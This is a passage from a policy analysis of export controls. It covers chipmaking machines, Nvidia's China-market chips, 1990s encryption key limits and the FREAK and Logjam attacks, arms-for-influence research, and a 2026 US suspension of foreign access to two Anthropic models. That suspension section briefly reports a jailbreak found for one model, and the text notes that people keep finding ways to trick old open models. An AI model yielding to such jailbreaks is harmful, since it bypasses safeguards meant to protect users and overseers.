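Two generations was also an odd lag to choose for military purposes, because a lag behind the frontier protects little if the dangerous use needs only an old product. The F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, used a processor with 0.8-micron features. China could already make chips at least four generations better than that, although its arms industry had trouble turning good components into working weapons.

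### Why one country's controls failed

The United States belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. It was the only member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking machines. Members could not veto one another's sales and had not agreed to refuse a customer that another member had turned down.

In May 1998 the Commerce Department stopped Emcore, a New Jersey company, from selling a Chinese research institute a machine for making specialised chips used in missiles and satellites. The institute bought an equivalent machine from Aixtron in Germany, and Washington sent a diplomatic protest. In 2001 a Shanghai chipmaker grew tired of waiting for an American licence, cancelled its order with the Californian company ETEC and bought from Micronic in Sweden. The Commerce Department later approved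 the sale of a more advanced ETEC machine to the same customer.

Export law has a test for this problem, called foreign availability, which is met when a buyer can get a comparable product in sufficient quantity from another supplier. In that case, the control mainly costs the exporter a sale. But GAO found that the government had not completed a foreign availability study of chipmaking machines since 1987. Companies had stopped requesting these studies because an earlier one took several years and was out of date when it appeared.

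The United States also sold a good deal, so foreign sellers were only part of the explanation. Between 1997 and 2000 it approved about 65% of licence applications for chipmaking machines and denied applications worth just 0.4% of the total value. Licences usually limited what customers could make with the machines, but American officials had not inspected the equipment in China for five years. The episode is therefore good evidence that a loosely enforced control fails when others sell the same goods, but weaker evidence about a strict one.

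An export control is more likely to work when only one company sells the product. The Dutch company ASML is the sole commercial supplier of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip features. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew ASML's licence to ship one to China, and no other company could fill the order.

### Sullivan's case for the largest possible lead

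On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the idea of keeping a fixed lead (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He described the old approach as a "sliding scale" on which America needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For technologies such as advanced processors and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

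His reason was that so many other technologies, including AI and modern weapons, depend on these chips. He also said that sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. Export controls could wear down an adversary as well as keep new technology from it.

On a sliding scale, the customer gets better products whenever the supplier advances, as under a one-generation rule for model weights. A fixed limit holds the customer at the same level, so the gap grows each year unless the customer learns to make the product itself. In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan wrote that American policy had long assumed China would stay a few steps behind and dependent on Western technology, and that this had proved wrong.

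Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department published controls on AI chips and on the machines for making them. Within about a month Nvidia had a weaker chip ready for Chinese customers.

### What Nvidia removed from its chips

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that both did a great deal of arithmetic and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company made a version for China, the A800, that did the same arithmetic but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it modified the newer H100 in the same way, cutting its link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, and called the result the H800.

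Link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep sharing their results. But software can reduce the need for sharing, so when Nvidia slowed the H800's links, it weakened the part of the chip that a skilled customer could most easily compensate for. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about eight weeks, and its technical report describes how engineers arranged the work around the slower links.

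In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed condition and limited computing power directly. Its main measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H800 scored about 989 × 16, or 15,824, against a limit of 4,800. The rule also restricted some slower chips that had high computing power for their size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 148 × 16, or 2,368.

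The H20 did 85% less arithmetic than the H100 but had more memory and could read it about a fifth faster. This made it poor for training models but good for using them to answer users, because a chip running a finished model spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. That use became more valuable as developers built models that reason at length before they answer. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, which stopped sales. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China.

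| Chip | What Nvidia cut | On sale to China | How long it stayed legal | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Link speed, by a third | November 2022 | 11 months | H20 |
| H800 | Link speed, by more than half | March 2023 | 7 months | H20 |
| H20 | Arithmetic, by 85% | Early 2024 | About 14 months, then again from July 2025 | H200 |
| H200 | Nothing | Permission announced December 2025 | No general ban by November 2026, when Nvidia stopped shipping | No successor announced |

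In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if it paid the United States 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The chips are made in Taiwan, and the government had them pass through the United States on their way to China so that it could collect the money as a tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explained.

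The H200 was a full-strength chip, though Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had surpassed it. It did nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20 by the government's measure. The US government had moved from allowing sales of a weakened chip to allowing sales of an older flagship, and OpenAI's gpt-oss and xAI's Grok 2.5 differ in the same way. Three years after Sullivan's speech, the government was using a sliding scale again.

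### Lutnick's "fourth best"

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, explained the thinking on CNBC on 15 July 2025, just after the reversal on the H20. "We don't sell them our best stuff, not our second best stuff," he said, in remarks reported by Quartz, and he ranked the H20 fourth. Because China could build its own chips, the United States wanted to stay one step ahead so that China would keep buying American ones. Rabello (2025) summarizes the aim in *Lutnick* as selling enough that Chinese "developers get addicted to the American technology stack."

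A technology stack is everything a developer builds on, from the chip to the programming tools. Nvidia's tools run properly only on its own chips, so a company that has spent years writing software with them has to redo much of that work to switch to Huawei, Nvidia's main rival in China. Open-weight models are easier to replace, so developers are less tied to them.

Lutnick was describing two different rules, which can conflict. "Fourth best" compares the chip with the seller's best, and "one step ahead" compares it with what the buyer can make. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910B, already on sale in China, was about twice as fast at arithmetic as the H20, so the fourth-best American chip was behind the Chinese one in that respect. The H20 still sold because of its memory, its software and the number Nvidia could supply.

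The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to Lutnick in August proposing a "rolling technical threshold". American companies would sell China only chips slightly better than the best it could produce in commercial quantities, and China's total computing power would stay below 10% of America's. The limit on chip quality is a ceiling rule with a small margin added. The limit on total computing power has no equivalent for open weights, because anyone can copy them.

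### Beijing turns the chips away

OODA Loop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, relaying a Financial Times report, said Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks "insulting". Talk of addicting China to a foreign product recalls the opium that British merchants sold there in the nineteenth century. The authorities told large technology companies to stop ordering the H20. TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chip quicker than expected* called the comments a trigger for tighter restrictions. But China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years and might have acted anyway.

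Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended that October, although Washington had allowed sales again by then. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had also ordered data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips.

The H200 was a much better offer, and Beijing still let in very few. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales of 272,000 AI chips to China, some of them to companies the Pentagon lists as helping the Chinese military, according to Bloomberg data cited in ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026). In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*,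 2026).

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips began in August, when Beijing granted ByteDance and Tencent import licences case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Chinese companies can use chips in data centres abroad, so they could gain computing power without making factories and offices at home depend on Nvidia.

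Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the sales, because an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars and $2.4 billion would buy only about 100,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales or the estimate is too high.

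On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. The US government had issued new export rules the day before, and the Chinese government was still withholding its approval.

### Whether weaker chips slowed Huawei or helped it

Supporters of the sales believe that every Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre replaces one that Huawei would have sold. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December 2026 that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). He has a large financial interest in this argument, but Beijing lent it some support by forbidding purchases of Nvidia chips, which suggests that Chinese developers probably still preferred them. If they had been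 free to buy the chips, they would have written more software for Nvidia's hardware and less for Huawei's.

The weakened chips may instead have encouraged Chinese self-sufficiency. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 to China for 11 months and the H800 for seven, and the US government stopped and restarted H20 sales within four months. Chinese companies that planned around American chips learned that their supply could end without warning. The H20 was also easier for Huawei to compete with than the H100 would have been. By October 2025 Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. James judged in August 2026 that the H200 had come too late because Chinese chips had taken over.

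The sales and restrictions did not create China's ambition to make its own chips. At most, they changed how fast it pursued that goal. GAO reported in 2002 that self-sufficiency in chips was already a stated goal, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the plan to build a world-leading industry by 2030 dates from 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls.

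Selling Nvidia chips to China slows Huawei down if Huawei is short of customers. If it is short of factory capacity instead, it will sell every chip it can make anyway, and American sales add to China's computing power. Production figures suggest that factory capacity is the limit. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the 910C, in 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) made the same point in July 2025, arguing against selling the H20 because Chinese companies could not match Nvidia's output.

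If the figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is accurate, they equalled a year of Huawei's planned 910C production, and each was somewhat faster than a 910C. Beijing was willing to leave that much computing power in storage while Chinese developers were short of it, to avoid depending on the United States. A foreign government with the same concern could discourage its companies from using American open-weight models, although it would have less reason to, because these models can run without their developer's involvement.

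This evidence suggests that chips matter less to Huawei's future than the machines for making them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes selling either to China. Controls on both are hard to enforce. After 11 hours of questions in Congress, Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but maintained that the company had not known (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Smuggling weakens the case for controlling chips instead of limiting open weights, though smugglers still have to physically move each chip, while open weights can be downloaded.

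### Forty-bit keys

Encryption software is the closest precedent for model weights because it can travel as easily. It scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of zeros and ones called bits. Someone without the key can try every possible key until the message makes sense. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys to try (The New York Times, 1997).

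| Key length | Possible keys | Search compared with 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 2 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 65,536 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

Until late 1996, American law treated products with encryption keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The government wanted to be able to read the messages of foreign spies, terrorists and criminals. Netscape, which made the most popular web browser of the time, therefore produced a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

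In July 1995 a programmer named Hal Finney recorded a session protected by the export version and challenged others to decrypt it. The next month Damien Doligez, a French researcher, posted the key, which he had found using 120 workstations and two supercomputers for eight days. Three programmers in Britain, Australia and Sweden had found the same key two hours before him. When Finney set a second challenge, volunteers pooling their computers over the internet needed less than 32 hours.

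Netscape replied that 40-bit keys were still good enough for ordinary credit card payments, because breaking one message would take $10,000 or more of computing. It also advised customers to use 128-bit keys wherever they could, and asked for help lobbying against the rules that kept most of the world from using them. By January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had broken the export version on a single $83,000 machine, at a cost of $584 per session, according to the machine's maker, Integrated Computing Engines (1996).

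At that price a 56-bit key would have cost 65,536 times as much, or about $38 million. But each time the price of computing halved, every key in effect lost one bit, so a 40-bit limit that looked cautious when officials chose it protected foreign users less every year. In October 1997 another group of volunteers found a 56-bit key, and the software industry began to argue that 56 bits was also too few.

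### Foreign sellers and the end of the limit

Buyers who cared about security had alternatives. PGP, a free American program for strong encryption, had spread around the world since 1991. Eric Young, the Australian in the trio that beat Doligez, had co-written SSLeay, a free implementation of Netscape's security system with full-length keys. The export limit therefore mostly affected people who used whatever came with their browser. Spies and organised criminals, who had the strongest reasons to hide their messages, could download something better.

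President Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's list of munitions to the Commerce Department in November 1996. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted plans for "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. His order also exempted encryption from the foreign availability test. He wrote that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from other countries, and that debating their availability publicly would reveal secrets.

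That argument has some merit. Strong encryption hinders eavesdropping far more when it is in every copy of a leading browser than when it is in a product few people install. Similarly, an obscure open-weight model with dangerous abilities may spread less than a popular one. The argument is weaker for AI, though, because a single attacker with the obscure model may be enough to cause serious harm.

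Foreign competition kept growing. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used encryption stronger than 56 bits, and the foreign products were on average as good as American ones. Some foreign companies advertised that American encryption might be weak and would involve a lot of paperwork.

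The growth of Brokat, a German company, showed what an American company could lose. Brokat started by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. By then encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, because customers who had come for security went on to buy its other products.

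The survey's numbers need some caution because an industry group that opposed the controls partly funded the survey, and it counted products, not sales. The internet was growing so fast that foreign products would have multiplied under any rules, and Hoffman and colleagues recommended economic research to separate the causes. A 1996 government study that they summarise found that American software still dominated worldwide. Most foreign customers apparently accepted weak encryption when it came with a good browser.

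Distrust was harder to measure. Foreign governments and competitors told customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. This was an exaggeration, but Washington's insistence on key recovery made the claim easy to believe, as did the international edition of Lotus Notes, an American office email program. From 1996, that edition gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 24 bits of each 64-bit key, so the agency had only 40 left to find.

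The limit on key length rose in stages. In December 1998 the Wassenaar countries stopped controlling exports of products with keys of up to 56 bits, and of mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. Committees in both houses of Congress advanced encryption bills in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, but neither became law. On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any strength to non-government customers almost everywhere, after a technical review. In the 2000 fiscal year it denied nine of 1,094 licence applications.

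Officials still said the remaining controls worked because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001). That supply later spread out. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, about two-thirds of them from outside the United States.

### FREAK and Logjam

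American websites had to serve foreign customers, so their servers supported both strong and export-grade encryption. Few operators removed the weak option after 2000. Most browsers no longer requested it, and it seemed harmless.

In March 2015, researchers at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK. At the start of a secure connection, a browser sends the server a list of the kinds of encryption it supports. An attacker on the same network could change that message to request export-grade encryption. The server would reply with an export-grade key, and several browsers had a programming mistake that made them accept the key even though they hadn't requested it. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter everything the user sent.

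The export keys were 512 bits long but far weaker than the 128-bit keys described above. They were RSA keys, which an attacker can break by finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a known larger number, and there are much faster ways to do this than trying every possibility. Breaking a 512-bit key took an international team several months in 1999. In 2015 it took about seven and a half hours on rented computers and cost around $100. Many servers each kept the same export key until somebody restarted them, so breaking one key could expose many users.

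Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade RSA. Among the million most popular domains, 9.6% did. The NSA's public website also accepted it. Safari, Internet Explorer, Android's browser and OpenSSL, the widely used successor to SSLeay, all had the mistake. Young had started SSLeay as a way around the American limit, and it supported the weak mode so that it could communicate with exported American software.

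Logjam followed in May. It attacked Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing keys, and exploited a flaw in the protocol's design, so browsers without the FREAK mistake were vulnerable too. David Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4% of the million most popular domains supported the export version of Diffie-Hellman. Most of those servers relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After spending a week on initial calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. In 2016 a third attack, DROWN, used 40-bit export encryption in an obsolete protocol and threatened about a third of all secure web servers.

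Researchers found and reported these weaknesses, and nobody has shown how often criminals or governments had used them before then. But anyone could have used the export mode, which Congress and the White House had meant for foreigners, against an American shopper or bank customer. Once a weaker version is part of a shared system, it can put users at home at risk as well as those abroad.

An old open-weight model could cause a similar problem if a company builds it into a product and forgets about it. Researchers will keep finding new ways to trick that model, and the copies in use will not improve. Browser makers dealt with FREAK and Logjam by sending updates to hundreds of millions of devices within weeks. The developer of a downloaded model can publish a better one, but each user has to choose to install it.

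## Whether dependence on a supplier buys political influence

Egypt relied on Soviet arms for two decades and then changed sides, and when Nvidia's H20 chip was offered to China, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it. These cases show that dependence can fail to give a supplier influence, but not how often it fails. Political scientists have studied this by comparing many countries, almost always with data on weapons or military aid. In this research, American attempts to gain influence through arms failed more often than they succeeded, and governments that received American military aid cooperated less than those that received none.

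These studies concern goods that a supplier can withhold, as the US government withheld two of Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026. A supplier of open weights cannot withhold a model it has already released, so it has to gain influence in some other way.

### What the statistical studies found

In *Arms as Influence*, Sislin (1994) studied 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to make arms recipients comply with American wishes. He classed each as a success or a failure and tested 16 possible explanations with logit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success. Success was more likely when the United States used promises or rewards, sought a change in the recipient's foreign policy, or dealt with a civilian government.

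The United States also did better when it supplied more of the recipient's weapons, which supports the idea that dependence creates leverage. But it did better in the first half of the Cold War too, when it was stronger relative to other countries. Some of its influence probably came from that strength, which a smaller supplier could not gain by selling the same goods.

According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that wants far fewer arms sales, Sislin counted 80 successes, or 42%. Cato objects that in 30 of them the United States was only buying something: access to bases in 20 cases, raw materials in five, and further orders for American weapons in five. Cato puts the success rate without those cases at 31%, which matches 50 successes in 161 attempts. That calculation seems to remove the successful purchases but keep any failed ones. If 20 other attempts to buy such things had failed,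 for example, removing those too would raise the rate to 50 in 141, or 35%.

Military aid has a worse record. *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (Sullivan, Tessman and Li, 2011) compares three theories using events data, which are coded records of how governments behaved toward one another, from 1990 to 2004. Patricia Sullivan later summarised the theories for general readers in *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* One predicts that more aid brings more cooperation. Another predicts defiance, because leaders do not want their own people to see them as American puppets. The third, called reverse leverage, treats the amount of aid as a sign of how much the United States needs the recipient. For example, Pakistan could find another source of weapons more easily than the United States could find another country next to Afghanistan.

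The results mostly fitted reverse leverage. Governments that received aid were less cooperative than those that did not, although some became more cooperative as their aid increased. The United States tended to cut aid after a recipient became more cooperative and often increased it after a recipient became less so, which is the opposite of using aid as a reward or punishment.

*Arms for influence?* (Spindel 2023) uses American archives to trace the same reversal, in which the recipient influences the supplier. In the 1970s, while Washington was opening relations with Beijing, Taiwan's leaders kept reminding American officials that other allies were watching how they treated a loyal friend. Henry Kissinger said that the United States did not need Taiwan, but he worried about how suddenly abandoning it would affect other countries. American arms sales to Taiwan rose from $139.4 million in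 1977 to $209 million in 1980, even though Washington broke off official relations in between. Pakistan had tried a similar appeal earlier and got little from it, because it had been courting China. Two cases can show that a recipient can influence its supplier, but not that this usually happens.

Part of the difficulty is that "influence" covers different things. In *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, Krause (1991) distinguishes bargaining, structural and hegemonic power. Roughly, a supplier with bargaining power can change a particular decision. One with structural power shapes the choices open to a recipient, for instance because the recipient's whole air force uses the supplier's parts. One with hegemonic power affects what the recipient's leaders want. Sislin's count measures bargaining power, so it would miss the influence gained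 when a generation of officers trains in America and comes home with American ideas about defence.

### Threats that leave no record

The studies may also miss many successes. Suppose 100 governments depend on one supplier, and each is considering something the supplier would dislike. Sixty drop the idea because they fear losing supplies, and nobody outside hears of it. The supplier openly threatens the other 40, and ten give way. A researcher would count ten successes in 40 attempts, or 25%, although dependence had changed the behaviour of 70 of the 100 governments.

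*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) deals with a similar problem in research on military crises. States usually avoid confronting opponents they expect to stand firm, so the confrontations that do occur are not a representative sample.

Some quiet influence becomes visible. The Cato Institute reports that when the United States pressed Israel to stop selling arms to China, an Israeli official said that a country receiving $2 billion a year in American military aid had no choice but to comply. But records can also overstate the supplier's influence. A government may do something it had already decided to do and let Washington take the credit, and a researcher will then count a success that the weapons did not cause.

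Studies of aid have a further problem. Washington gives a lot of aid to governments whose help is valuable but uncertain, and these governments might cooperate less than others even if aid had no effect. In *Bang for the Buck?*, Tessman and Sullivan tried to correct for this in two ways. They estimated the effect of aid on cooperation together with the effect of cooperation on aid, and they used Heckman models, which first estimate which governments receive aid at all and then adjust the comparison. The 2011 study also accounted for how similar each government's preferences already were to America's. The negative result held, but these corrections are only as reliable as the researchers' model of why Washington helps some countries and not others.

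The negative correlation between military aid and security cooperation has held up well enough that researchers are still trying to explain it. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) calls it puzzling and proposes a new explanation. *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, And Incentives For Counterterrorism Cooperation* argues that paying a government to fight terrorists can backfire when that government has more pressing strategic priorities. Pakistan's main concern, for example, was India.

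### Pakistan's F-16s after 1990

In the 1980s the United States wanted Pakistan to pass weapons to Afghan rebels and to stop developing a nuclear bomb. Pakistan willingly passed on the weapons, since it also wanted Soviet troops out of Afghanistan, but it conceded almost nothing on the bomb. Paul (1992), in *Influence through Arms Transfers*, describes how President Reagan asked Pakistan in 1984 to enrich uranium to no more than 5%, which is enough for a power station. Pakistan went on to produce weapons-grade uranium, and in 1986 Reagan offered it $4.02 billion in new aid.

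American law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this while the Soviet war in Afghanistan lasted. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush refused. The United States suspended about $600 million in arms and economic aid for the coming year. It also stopped delivering F-16s that Pakistan had already been paying for and stored 28 of them in the Arizona desert.

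Pakistan's response was modest. It publicly admitted that it could build a bomb, and in June 1991 it proposed a conference with India, China, Russia and the United States on banning nuclear weapons from South Asia. Paul thought American pressure was one reason Pakistan had not tested a device. In May 1998 India carried out nuclear tests. President Clinton offered to release the F-16s if Pakistan did not follow, but Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month. At the end of the year the United States agreed to repay Pakistan for the aircraft in cash and goods.

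During the cut-off, Pakistan bought more weapons from China, as it had in earlier suspensions. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) notes that Chinese weapons were for a long time too simple to replace American ones. Pakistan and China then developed the JF-17 fighter together, and Pakistan now builds it. But Pakistan kept its older F-16s flying and ordered new ones in 2006, when the United States again needed its help in Afghanistan. According to the Stimson Center, Pakistan has made some narrow concessions over the years to keep receiving parts.

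The United States therefore had some leverage, but little compared with what it was asking for. A few dozen fighter jets mattered less to the recipient than the threat from a nuclear-armed neighbour. Paul concludes that arms give a supplier little influence over decisions on which the recipient's security depends.

### Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme

Turkey had more to lose, because it was a partner in building the F-35, made parts for it and planned to buy about 100. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the system's radar to learn how to detect the F-35, and warned Turkey that it could not have both. The first S-400 equipment arrived in July 2019, and the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme within days.

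The punishment had some effect, even though the threat had failed. The Stimson Center reports that Turkey did not activate the S-400 because it feared further sanctions and wanted to buy new F-16s. Turkey threatened to buy Russian fighters instead, but many observers considered this a bargaining tactic. Turkey was the largest foreign operator of the F-16, and its bases, mechanics and factories all worked with NATO equipment. Its other usual suppliers were also NATO members, and they sometimes agreed together to restrict sales to it.

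Turkey also used leverage. Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022, and every existing member had to agree. Turkey held out until January 2024, and days after it ratified Sweden's membership, the State Department approved the sale of 40 F-16s to Turkey. Sislin's method would be hard to apply to this case, because the sale was partly Washington's means of getting Sweden into NATO and partly a concession Turkey won by blocking Sweden.

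Turkey also worked to reduce its dependence on its suppliers. It had started building up its arms industry in response to an American embargo from 1975 to 1978, imposed after Turkish troops occupied part of Cyprus. By about 2020 it was importing 30% of its defence equipment, down from 70%. Turkey's own fighter, the Kaan, first flew in February 2024, and in October 2025 the country ordered 20 Typhoon fighters from Britain. The Stimson Center finds it hard to identify any Turkish policy that dependence on American arms changed in America's favour, except for steps Turkey took to keep the arms coming.

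Both countries kept seeking F-16s because they already had pilots, spare parts and repair shops for them. Few users of open-weight models have invested that much in one.

### Nineteen days in June 2026

The first large cut-off of an AI service came on 12 June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

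The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told senior officials that his researchers had found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

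On 26 June the government let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. Four days later, after the Commerce Department had reviewed the security concerns, the government lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The public could use Fable 5 worldwide again from 1 July, 19 days after the order.

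Foreign reactions were strongest in Europe. Chatham House noted that the European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had in effect used the "kill switch" some Europeans had warned about. European Business Magazine's *The AI War Has Already Begun* quoted Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, as saying that "the AI war has already begun". Shamir (2026) found in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that politicians as far apart as Attal and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders had made similar calls for European control of AI.

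The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", The Decoder reported. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, described the order as another step toward making such cut-offs normal. In industry, the European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call — This Is the Reckoning* (2026) demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty, and Birchall's *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (2026) set out lessons for European executives.

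Europeans disagreed about the remedy. Some researchers wanted a large joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy. Turkey had done both, building its own fighter jet while bargaining for American ones. European officials and executives made many statements in June, but these are weak evidence of lasting change because access returned before most customers would have had time to switch suppliers.

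Washington asked foreign governments for nothing in return for restoring the models, so the order was not an attempt at influence, but it made any later threat more believable. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. If countries have to earn a place in such a scheme, the United States will have a reward to offer, and Sislin's results suggest that rewards work better than threats.

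A company running a downloaded model on its own computers would have noticed no change on 12 June, which shows how much leverage a supplier gives up by publishing weights.

### How widely developers use Chinese open models

China has the most to gain if open weights do bring influence. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, estimated that 20% to 30% of the start-ups he met in 2025 used open models, and that 80% of those used Chinese ones. This implies that 16% to 24% of the start-ups, or roughly one in five, used a Chinese open model. The 80% figure is often misquoted as the share of all American start-ups and cited as proof that China is already winning. Casado's figures were his own estimates and did not come from a survey.

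Counts of downloads and usage from the same year suggest that use of Chinese open models is large but not overwhelming. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American ones. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, reported that Chinese open models handled about 13% of its traffic on average over a year, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Both measures are biased, because automated systems download the same file many times and OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for cheap models.

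These figures don't measure how hard it would be for users to switch models. Singapore's national AI programme, which adapts open models to the languages of Southeast Asia, has already switched. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, then released one based on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025. Its engineers chose Qwen because it suited the task, and they could choose a different model for the next version.

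### What a supplier of weights could still withhold

There is no publicly documented case of a state using open weights to gain a concession from another state. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because capable open models have existed for only a few years and governments seldom announce that they have made a concession.

The closest thing to an attempt to gain political influence from dependence on open models came from a company, Meta. In July 2024 it said it would not release its coming models that handle images in the European Union, because it found the rules there too unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 3.2, published that September, barred companies based in the EU from using those models, and the Llama 4 licence did the same in 2025. Meta was withholding later versions and restricting its licences to put pressure on regulators. Nobody has shown that the EU changed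 a rule to get the models. European companies could meanwhile use other open models with similar abilities, including Chinese ones.

Withholding later versions is probably the strongest threat a supplier of weights has, because an old model loses value as better ones appear. This threat works only if no other developer is about to publish something as good. Licence terms are a weaker threat, since they do not stop a foreign government that has the files from using the model.

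Hosting gives more leverage, because many users rent open models from cloud companies, often American ones. Washington could order those companies to stop serving a country. This leverage comes from controlling the computers, so the United States would have it over users of Qwen as well as Llama. A developer can also tune its model to run best on particular chips. In September 2025, DeepSeek released a model with software ready for Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. This could help sell Huawei's hardware, but other engineers with the weights can write software for other chips.

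The values in a model could have a slower effect. American government testers reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives several times as often as the American models they tested. A student who asks such a model about Taiwan every week may absorb some of its answers, which would be hegemonic power in Krause's sense. But users can see a model's answers and retrain the model to change them. Within weeks of DeepSeek R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to discuss subjects that China censors. Most users will not retrain a model, and nobody has measured whether the original answers change their politics.

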